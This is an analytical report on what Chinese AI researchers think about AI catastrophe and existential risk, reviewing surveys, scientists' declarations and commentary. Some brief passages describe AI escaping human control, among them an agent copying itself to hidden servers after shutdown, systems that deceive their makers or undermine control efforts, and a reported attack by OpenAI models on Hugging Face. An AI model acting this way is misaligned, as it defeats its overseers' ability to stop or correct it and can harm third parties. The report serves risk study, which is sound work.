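# What Chinese AI researchers think about AI risk: the surveys, the interviews and their limits

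## Who has been asked, and about what

A few surveys and interviews cover what Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, how governments should regulate it, and whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use. Most of the surveys went to authors at international conferences, where Chinese researchers are one subgroup among many. The only sizeable survey in China itself dates from 2021. Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports 1,032 valid answers to it, fewer than a third of them from people working in AI. The other evidence from China comes from a poll of students at two Beijing universities and some interviews and laboratory visits, all of which involved far fewer people.

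These views matter outside China because Chinese laboratories build models nearly as capable as the best in the world. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an annotated bibliography, noted that in June 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had models in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, although American models held the first five places. Such rankings change from month to month, but the two companies' practice of publishing many of their models for anyone to download is more lasting. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can withdraw it if the model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published. Safety therefore depends a good deal on what its engineers thought worth checking before release.

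Researchers can also put pressure on employers and governments. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, and Google did not renew the contract. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite the petition as an example of technical staff shaping how their field is governed. It is much less clear whether engineers in Chinese companies have similar leverage. But leading Chinese scientists do help to build institutions. Wagner and colleagues list a study by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest of the people behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

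### Who counts as a Chinese AI researcher

In the strict sense, a Chinese AI researcher is someone who does AI research or engineering in mainland China. Surveyors often know where respondents took their first degree rather than where they work. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used the university of the first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, and warned that many of their Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia. Under that rule, a Tsinghua University graduate who has spent fifteen years at a company in California counts as Chinese, while a Shanghai engineer with a first degree from Michigan counts as American.

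The two definitions can pick out almost separate groups. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked about trust in the American and Chinese militaries, but only of respondents who did research in one of those two countries. Of the 126 answers, 116 came from people working in the United States and ten from people working in China. Yet when they grouped answers about AI governance problems by where respondents took their first degree, they had between 17 and 31 answers per problem from graduates of Chinese universities. Most of these graduates probably no longer worked in China.

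Researchers who emigrated are likely to hold different opinions from those who stayed in China, because they read different news, live under different laws and work for different employers. People who choose to leave may also differ from those who stay in their opinions about technology or government. Results from Chinese graduates in California are therefore weak evidence, at best, of what engineers in Hangzhou think.

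A researcher's job matters as well as their location. A professor chooses research topics, publishes under their own name and may advise a ministry. A company engineer works towards a product, answers to a manager and may never publish. Engineers who don't publish are hard to reach through surveys that recruit from lists of authors. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed authors across the world, and 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Professors may know more about long-run arguments over AI, and engineers more about what a laboratory tests before a release, so one group's answers can't be taken to represent the other's without further evidence.

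Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities, the two most prestigious in the country, through online forums open to all current students there. Some of these students will run laboratories or ministries one day, but others will become lawyers or historians, and the pollsters did not set out to recruit AI researchers. Wagner and colleagues advise caution about any claim that "China does X", because people and agencies within the country have different aims. Claims about what Chinese researchers think call for the same caution.

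### The terms in the questions

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe in this sense, even though humanity would survive and probably recover.

Existential risk means, more narrowly, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. The second outcome could be, for example, a world in which people are alive but AI systems run the economy and the armies, and people cannot take the decisions back. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put both outcomes into a single question, so the answers don't show whether a respondent feared one or both.

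Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to servers unknown to its operators and keep working after they had switched off the original. Loss of control doesn't have to end in catastrophe, since the system may be too weak to do much damage. A catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, as in the case of the terrorists with the virus, whose AI system did exactly what they wanted.

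AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that ran the conference surveys of 2016 and 2023, asked about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task, including wiring houses, proving theorems and nursing patients, better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues told respondents to set aside tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

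Zeng and Sun used the term "strong AI" to cover both artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that reaches the human level in all aspects, and superintelligence, which surpasses it in all aspects. Strong AI is a lower bar than HLMI, because a machine that equalled people at everything but cost ten times their wages would count as strong AI but not as HLMI. Chinese answers about strong AI and Western answers about HLMI therefore refer to different machines, which would perhaps arrive in different decades.

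Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek did this with its model R1 in January 2025. A company that only lets customers send questions to a model on its own servers has not released the weights. In 2019, before the present debate, Zhang and colleagues already asked separately about sharing the description of a method and sharing the trained model.

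### The form of the answer

The surveyors also asked for different kinds of answer, which affects what can be compared. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities. Each respondent randomly received one of three versions of the extinction question: about future AI advances in general, about human inability to control advanced AI, or about the next 100 years. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, and invited people to write down which risks they had in mind. Corvino and Li had students rank possible causes of human extinction, including misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from its makers' goals), nuclear war and pandemics. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate the importance of governance problems, from biased hiring to the failure of critical AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 3. O'Donovan and colleagues considered forecasts of extinction a poor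 guide to what researchers think, and asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% but expects mass unemployment within the decade. She would write "10" in the first of these surveys, probably answer yes in the second, and might well write "jobs" in the last. Because one opinion could produce three different headlines, it is worth checking whether respondents had the same task before treating a gap between two surveys as a gap between two countries.

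### How the surveyors found people

A sampling frame is the list or channel from which a surveyor picks people to invite. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from a public archive of preprints. They gathered 43,325 papers, extracted the names of 165,226 authors and wrote to a random 99,516 of them. Engineers with no paper in the archive could not be invited.

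The response rate is the share of invited people who respond, so it depends on what counts as responding. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who began the questionnaire. The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3% of those invited. Zeng and Sun posted an open link, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and a response rate can't be calculated.

Zeng and Sun used a convenience sample, which consists of people who were easy to reach and whose chance of taking part is unknown. They spread their survey link through friend groups and personal feeds on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Even a large sample of this kind can lean towards people who resemble the surveyors' acquaintances.

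### The main surveys

The table lists the surveys by when people answered them, which can be up to two years before publication. Three of the six predate the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass public.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who was asked | Language | Total sample | Chinese AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 (before ChatGPT) | Authors at two machine learning conferences | English, as published | 352 | Unknown; sorted by first degree |
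| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 (before ChatGPT) | Authors at the same two conferences | English, as published | 524 | 17–31 per governance problem, by first degree |
| Zeng and Sun | May–July 2021 (before ChatGPT) | Chinese AI scholars and developers, and people in other fields | Probably Chinese | 1,032 | About 298 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | English, as published | 2,778 | Unknown; sorted by region of first degree |
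| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | Students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities | Chinese | 1,028 | Unknown |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | English | 4,260 | About 300, by country of work |

The two figures near 300 are calculated from published percentages. Zeng and Sun classed 14.15% of their respondents as AI scholars and 14.73% as working in AI research and development, which makes about 146 and 152 people, or 298 in total. Of the 3,765 respondents who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, 8% named China, which makes about 301. These are the largest known groups of people doing AI work in China in any of the six surveys. The two groups were asked different questions three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and the other after.

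The table's totals for the conference surveys overstate the evidence, because most respondents saw only part of the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents in 2023, but only 1,321 answered the most widely distributed version of the extinction question, and 655 answered the least widely distributed. They grouped respondents by the region of their first degree, so "Asia" combines graduates of Chinese universities with graduates of Indian, Japanese and Korean ones.

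Zeng and Sun see their early fieldwork as an advantage because few people in 2021 had heard much about strong AI, so the answers were closer to the respondents' own first thoughts. But those respondents had no experience of the systems that later set off the public debate. Even the newest answers in the table date from July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek published R1, and much in Chinese AI has changed since then.

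Some readers of this evidence conclude that Chinese researchers share their Western colleagues' worry about catastrophe. Others conclude that Chinese researchers worry less about catastrophe, or worry mainly about nearer-term harms such as misuse and unemployment. A third group thinks small samples, political caution and translation make the evidence too weak to support either conclusion.

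## The case that Chinese researchers share the worry about catastrophe

Those who hold this view claim that most Chinese AI researchers, like many of their Western colleagues, think advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. They say the two groups differ mainly in which dangers they would deal with first. Their figures come from the 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun. The rest of their evidence is what well-known Chinese scientists have signed, said and founded since 2023.

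### The survey of 2021

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Kang Sun is a research fellow. Between 18 May and 14 July 2021, they ran an anonymous 13-question survey that was open to anyone with the link. Respondents could skip any question. The link circulated on WeChat, and invitations also went out through four scientific bodies: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the China Computer Federation, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Association of Automation. The respondents included 63 people with fellowships or similar honours from these bodies. Zeng and Sun received 1,049 questionnaires, discarded 17 as invalid and published the results in 2023.

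About 29% of the valid respondents were AI scholars and developers, 27.33% came from other natural sciences, 5.33% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38.47% from other professions. The survey's headline figures therefore mostly reflect the opinions of people outside AI.

| Answer | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
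| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Humans are willing to live in harmony with strong AI | About 69% | 75.81% |
| Strong AI can live in harmony with humans | About 69% | 69.35% |

The people with honours are the most eminent group in any of the surveys, but there are very few of them. Their percentages correspond to 44 of 61 people on existential risk and 49 of 62 on development. If three of the 44 had answered differently, they would have looked slightly less worried than everyone else as a group.

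Most respondents thought that people could achieve strong AI, including more than 76% of those in AI and 80.65% of those with honours. When Zeng and Sun asked in an open question what risks strong AI poses, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control it. Some respondents added that machines could go on to challenge or destroy humanity. Many others wrote about unemployment, unfairness and a wider gap between rich and poor, and some about machines that would enslave or replace people. Scientists with honours mentioned competition for resources, the lack of any trustworthy guarantee of safety, and the possibility that an AI system would attack people who did not share its ideology.

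This reading is harder to support because a smaller share of AI professionals than of other respondents believed in the existential risk. Their share must therefore have been below 68.41%. AI professionals were also more likely to favour development than scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 63.64% of whom favoured it, the lowest share of any group.

The lower figure for AI professionals has at least two possible explanations. They may have an interest in thinking well of the technology they work on. They were also more likely than humanities scholars to think that strong AI would never arrive, so the figure may partly reflect doubt that strong AI is possible rather than confidence that it would be safe.

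### How one person can hold both views

Many respondents saw an existential risk in strong AI but still wanted it developed. If everyone answered both questions, this group made up at least 45.54% of the sample, which is the share left if all of the 22.87% who did not support development also saw the risk. By the same arithmetic, at least 30 of the 63 scientists with honours held both views.

These answers are consistent with each other. The question about risk allowed only a yes or a no, so it recorded whether people saw a danger, not how large they thought it was. A researcher who believes that strong AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and a good chance of curing most cancers can honestly answer yes to both questions. When Zeng and Sun asked about benefits, 73.06% of respondents named some, most often higher productivity from machines that take over mental and repetitive work. Only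 3.97% saw no benefits, were unsure of them or thought the harms were greater.

Respondents also thought they had time. Few expected strong AI within ten years, and only three of the scientists with honours expected autonomous AI to reach human level by 2030. For someone who expected strong AI to take that long, supporting development in 2021 meant supporting decades of research, during which people might learn to control the technology. Zeng and Sun similarly do not want to stop development, but they warn that nobody can guarantee solutions will be ready before strong AI is, and they want work on the risks to start early.

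Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, helped Zeng and Sun with the early discussions of their survey and put them in touch with scientific organisations. He has publicly supported both a pause in training large models and continued development with stronger safeguards. In 2023 he signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute in the United States, that called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior scientists, reports that he said in a 2025 interview that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp but should build stronger shields. The essay also points out that BAAI has produced little safety research. That makes Huang's worry look less urgent in practice than in his speeches, though it doesn't show that he is insincere.

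Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Americans also combine worry about AI with work on building it. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, quotes Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI and wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

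### What leading scientists have signed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for scientists and public figures to sign, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that leading Chinese academics and industry figures, including Zeng, signed it. The statement compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit signatories to a probability, a date or a policy.

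The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, have produced longer and more specific texts. Two of the four founders are Chinese. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two are Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that participants at the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, warned of "unacceptable risks to humanity" from uncontrolled development.

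At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines. According to IDAIS, they wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. That September, in Venice, they asked states to set up joint bodies for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they stated that some existing systems have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them.

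The latest meeting was at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao and Zhang signed again. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the signatories' warning that, within a year, groups with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities now limited to states. They expected the misuse of biology to follow soon after, and listed loss of control as a later challenge. Chinese and Western scientists have therefore agreed on fairly detailed claims about how AI could cause a catastrophe, both with and without a loss of control.

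At the summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China's government joined the United States, the European Union and others in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several Chinese academics who attended, including Yao, also backed a statement that described advanced AI as an existential risk in the coming decades and asked developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. The academics' statement is better evidence of researchers' opinions than the declaration, which diplomats negotiated.

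A joint text also has to suit everyone who signs it, so scientists' individual statements are better evidence. Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects similar remarks. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose quotations that support its cause, but the remarks clearly express worry. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants.

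### China's AI safety body

In February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, some of the same people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about its origins. They trace the idea to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and they name Yao, Zeng, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying as the central figures.

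At the launch, the founders presented a document proposing that scientists and governments agree on warning levels for models that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier, and neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese founders could have left the subject out too, so including it suggests that they thought it important. Singer and colleagues judge their concern to be genuine.

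The government's reasons for supporting the association are less clear. Singer and colleagues think it mostly wanted a seat in international discussions. In June 2025, when they wrote, the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models as its British and American counterparts did. They describe its founders as a minority in a policy world that cares mainly about growth. The association is therefore good evidence of what its founders believe, but little evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

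### Brian Tse's claim

Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, a research group on AI safety and governance in Beijing and Singapore, made the broadest version of the argument in September 2026. He said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how they frame and prioritise them. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had just called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Chinese state newspapers had dismissed the call as a scheme to preserve American dominance. Tse did not think experts were divided along the same lines.

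Tse has met many of the people he describes, since his organisation has hosted safety discussions in China for years. But those who attend are probably more worried than those who stay away, and he was giving his own judgement rather than reporting a poll. His qualification also matters, because two engineers might agree that AI could kill everyone while one ranks that danger first and the other ranks it tenth, after fraud, deepfakes and lost jobs. They would agree about the risks in Tse's sense but still do quite different work.

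### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that very few people have signed anything. The lists that IDAIS publishes for its first three meetings name 17 people from Chinese institutions and companies. At least three of them are not AI researchers: Fu, Xue and the investor Edward Tian. The organisers also chose whom to invite, so the lists can't show how common the worry is.

Defenders reply that the signatories are more varied than the famous names suggest. They include two assistant professors and two research scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Signatories from industry include Zhang Peng and Tang Jie, the chief executive and chief scientist of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. DeepSeek has not signed these statements, but The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites a recent paper in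 which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors call the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". These examples show that the concern has reached some large companies, but not that most engineers there share it, and calling AI agents untrustworthy is a much weaker claim than saying that AI could cause human extinction.

Some sceptics suspect that Chinese scientists say such things mainly to reassure foreigners. The association's name gives them some support, because "safety" comes before "development" in the English version and after it in the Chinese. But the scientists' earlier record makes their suspicion less plausible. In 2015 Huang was already writing about machines that surpass the human brain, and wondered whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2022 Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen that people had already lost control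 of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Most of the remarks in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* come from Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given in China that nobody promoted abroad. The essay concedes that some scientists may talk about safety to look far-sighted, especially those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance about it.

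The people who ran the survey may have biased its sample. Zeng works on long-term risk, signed both the call for a pause and the extinction statement, and recruited respondents partly through friend groups. His acquaintances may well be more worried than other Chinese researchers. Two findings suggest that this bias was limited. The scientists with honours, who had ties to national bodies well beyond his circle, were at least as worried as the rest. AI professionals were also less convinced of the risk than outsiders, although the bias might be expected to be strongest in Zeng's own field. Even so, the survey used a convenience sample, so its results can't be treated as representative.

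The survey's age is a harder objection to answer. Its respondents answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when most of them saw strong AI as a distant prospect. Defenders think worry has grown since then. They can cite the scientists' increasingly specific warnings and a rise in Chinese technical research on AI safety, some of it on catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues say this rise was already noticeable by 2023. One study tested whether language models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But engineers who have used AI every day for years without seeing a disaster may have become less worried. The growth in research could also come from a few committed laboratories, with little change in the rest of the field.

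Chan, who writes on Chinese technology, rejects this view entirely. He argues that existential risk is not part of Chinese tech culture, and that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not warn about it as Altman did. Zhang Peng, who founded Zhipu AI, is at least a partial counterexample, because he signed the Beijing statement on preventing catastrophic and existential risks. Chan could answer that one signature doesn't show that the concern is part of the culture. The survey can't settle the matter either, since a researcher who answers yes to a question about extinction may never think about it at work.

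## The case that they worry less, and about nearer harms

Chan and several other writers on Chinese technology think that most people who build AI in China are not very afraid that it will destroy humanity. In their account, Chinese developers and officials see AI as powerful but manageable, a technology the state can govern as it governs the internet. These developers and officials think the point at which AI might escape human control is far off, and they worry more about deepfakes, dependence on chatbots and lost jobs. Most of the evidence for this view concerns companies and officials, but the best figures come from Corvino and Li's poll of students.

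### Scarce chips and a distant takeoff

Chan published his argument in September 2026, days after the heads of American AI companies called for slower development. It starts from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. If each generation of models did more of the work of building the next, progress might speed up until people no longer controlled it. Leaders of American companies think this takeoff could come soon. Chinese companies are working on self-improvement too, but Chan says they have much less computing power and make slower progress, so they believe the takeoff is a long way off. A company that believes this has little reason to slow down, and being behind gives it a reason to speed up.

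Chinese developers describe a severe shortage of computing power. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' total computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

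The shortage may also influence what Chinese scientists expect advanced AI to look like. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many of them think human-level AI will have to learn by acting in the physical world. Zhang Bo, for example, expects AI to interact first with people, then with virtual environments, and finally, through robots, with the physical world. Learning this way is slower than having software rewrite software, because a robot can't speed up the physical events it learns from. Qian suspects that such theories appeal to Chinese researchers partly because they make chips matter less and manufacturing, where China is strong, matter more.

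Chan's argument that China is short of chips could explain why Chinese researchers expect no takeoff there, but not why they would be calm about one in California, which could endanger people everywhere. 80,000 Hours also estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six months. Chan's explanation therefore works only if Chinese researchers also doubt that an American takeoff is close, or that there will be one at all.

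*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the American blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the second doubt to them. It argues that if the Chinese believed in superintelligence, they would not be so relaxed about an American lead of a year or two. The post infers this from China's industrial strategy, not from anything researchers have said about their beliefs.

People can also worry about a danger they think is distant. Zhang Bo, who expects human-level AI to take a long time, was already warning about loss of control in 2022. Andrew Yao considers robots crucial to the next stage of AI and has signed some of the strongest warnings about extinction.

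### A technology that the state can govern

Brian Tse thinks Chinese experts largely agree on the risks of AI, but he describes the government's outlook in much calmer terms. In an AFP report in Gulf News, he said that Beijing sees AI as "closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and manageable through regulation. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) describes a debate in Beijing about economic and industrial uses, whereas people in Washington sometimes speak of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Americans fit every new incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders judge each one without assuming that AGI is approaching.

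Confidence in the state's power also makes the danger seem smaller. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing could shut down a rogue AI, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* links this confidence to the government's record of policing the internet and locking down whole cities during the pandemic.

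These measures might well stop an AI system running in a Chinese data centre. They would do little about copies of it on foreign servers, and nothing about a virus already released.

China's AI rules were written to address dangers other than catastrophe. Developers must register most new public-facing models and put them through a series of tests, but NDTV reports that no law requires them to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. By Concordia AI's count, only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported the results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. This is consistent with the companies having little fear of catastrophe, although some may run tests and not publish the results.

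### Politics, dependence and lost work

According to Chan, Chinese policymakers worry more about fake videos of political leaders and chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. They also worry about harm to children, psychological dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could endanger the Communist Party. Some of these risks threaten the Party more than the public. An engineer may spend months on them because the law requires it, without believing that they are the most important risks of AI.

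Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates parts of a blog post about AI by Liu Shengyu, a worried DeepSeek engineer who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu imagines one future in which AI raises everyone's standard of living, and another in which a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would make his skills obsolete even if he stopped.

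Liu's worries about work and inequality fit the view that Chinese researchers care most about nearer harms. But he doesn't think progress is slow, so Chan's explanation fits him less well. Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still worry more about who will own it than about whether it will kill people. One post can't show how common that combination of views is, though this one spread widely in China.

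### Other explanations for the silence

The founders' silence about extinction, which Chan treats as a sign of their culture, may have other causes. Kevin Xu, who runs a US technology hedge fund, told AFP that American and Chinese concerns about AI safety are more alike than different, but that people in China don't fight over them in court or make them go viral.

Chinese companies may also expect others to solve the problem. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, both name AGI as their goal. But he said they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. Engineers at such a company might believe the danger is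 real and still do little about it.

Qian adds that the work of Chinese laboratories can differ from the way they describe it. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian sees both as attempts at recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. Someone who searched their statements for mentions of a takeoff would find none and could wrongly conclude that nobody there was working towards one.

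### What changed in 2026

Chan himself sees "some, limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. The head of China's main security agency later issued a rare warning that AI-led attacks could hit critical infrastructure. An American security company also used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly take over WeChat accounts.

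Chinese officials have also begun to talk about runaway AI. In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, and Chinese state media covered it widely. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" that month, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, later warned of "extreme loss of control". In September the authorities updated China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which now reflects some of Silicon Valley's fears about self-improving systems, according to NDTV.

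These statements weaken the claim that Chinese policy is concerned only with social and political harms, but they are less informative about what researchers think. Some scientists had warned about loss of control years before Xi did, and many engineers may not have changed their minds.

### The survey of students

Corvino and Li ran their poll from 18 to 20 April 2024 and received valid answers from 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. They recruited respondents through the two universities' student forums, known as "Treehole", and paid each one a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat. They used WeChat IDs to stop anyone answering twice from one account, and checked IP addresses to exclude outsiders.

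Corvino and Li modelled their Chinese questionnaire on earlier polls, most directly on a poll of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They could not translate every term literally. They replaced "transformative AI", for example, with the more familiar Chinese phrase for "frontier AI".

Corvino and Li did not weight the answers. Weighting corrects a sample that has too many people of one kind by making each of their answers count for less. Men made up 59.73% of the respondents. Neither university publishes its ratio of men to women, so they estimated it from departmental announcements, blog posts and other websites. Their estimate was about 60% men, so they decided that no correction was necessary. The sample may still have differed from the student body in other ways, since students who answer a poll about AI may well be more interested in the subject than their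 classmates.

| Statement or proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.49% | 12.46% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.16% | 43.29% | 21% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.03% | 8.65% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.68% | 60.7% | 13.62% |
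| AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race | 17.32% | 63.71% | 18.97% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.59% | 17.51% |

The summary at the top of the published report gives the figure for regulation as 31%, but the 85.3% in the body is correct. The students who disagreed or were unsure make up 14.68%, which leaves about 85.3%, and the summary itself calls support for regulation strong. The digits before the decimal point seem to have been dropped from the more exact figure, 85.31%, and apparently also from the figure on cooperation, which is 7% in the summary and 60.7% in the body. Anyone who quoted only the summary would report that most of these students did not want the government to regulate AI.

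The students' optimism resembles that of the Chinese public. In a Gallup poll published in September 2026, 93% of respondents in China who had heard of AI expected it to help people in their country, and 93% expected it to improve their own daily lives, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Such polls are weak evidence of what researchers think, and Sinica's *Afra Wang on Liangzhu, China’s Vibe-Coding Capital* (2026) suggests that some of this apparent optimism may be closer to acceptance.

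If every student answered both questions, at least 65% both expected AI to do more good than harm and wanted the government to regulate it. This is consistent with seeing AI as a useful technology that the state can manage. But support for regulation is also high in the United States. Corvino and Li cite three polls in which between 55% and 82% of American adults favoured it, depending on the wording.

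The answers on cooperation are harder to interpret. Corvino and Li infer that the 60.7% who disagreed with the statement believe safety requires cooperation between the two countries. Most of them probably do, but a student who thought AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed.

Fewer of the students supported a pause than adults in the United States. Rethink Priorities found 51% support there and YouGov found 58–61%, though both polled about a year earlier, closer to the open letter that called for a pause. Still, more than a third of these mostly optimistic students wanted the whole world to stop developing large AI systems for six months.

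### Low rank and low worry

Corvino and Li also asked students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. It received the fewest first-place rankings and the lowest total score across all rankings.

A student can rank AI last among extinction risks and still worry about it a lot. Suppose one student puts the chance of extinction at 20% from nuclear war and 5% from AI, while another puts them at 1% and 0.01%, and both place the other causes in between. Both rank AI last, but the first thinks extinction from AI is 500 times as likely as the second does. The American adults in Rethink Priorities' poll also ranked AI last among similar options, so the ranking can't show that Chinese students worry less than Americans.

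When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk ranked much higher. Surveillance or loss of privacy came first, with 26.64% of first choices. Existential risk had the second-most first choices but was third by total score, where misinformation also ranked above it. Wealth inequality, political tension and bias scored lower, and the welfare of AI systems came last.

The two rankings are compatible because each compared AI extinction risk with different alternatives. A student may think nuclear war much more likely than AI to end humanity and still find extinction by AI more troubling than a biased hiring program. The gap between first choices and total score also suggests that opinion was divided. More students chose existential risk than misinformation as their top concern, but the others must have ranked it lower on average.

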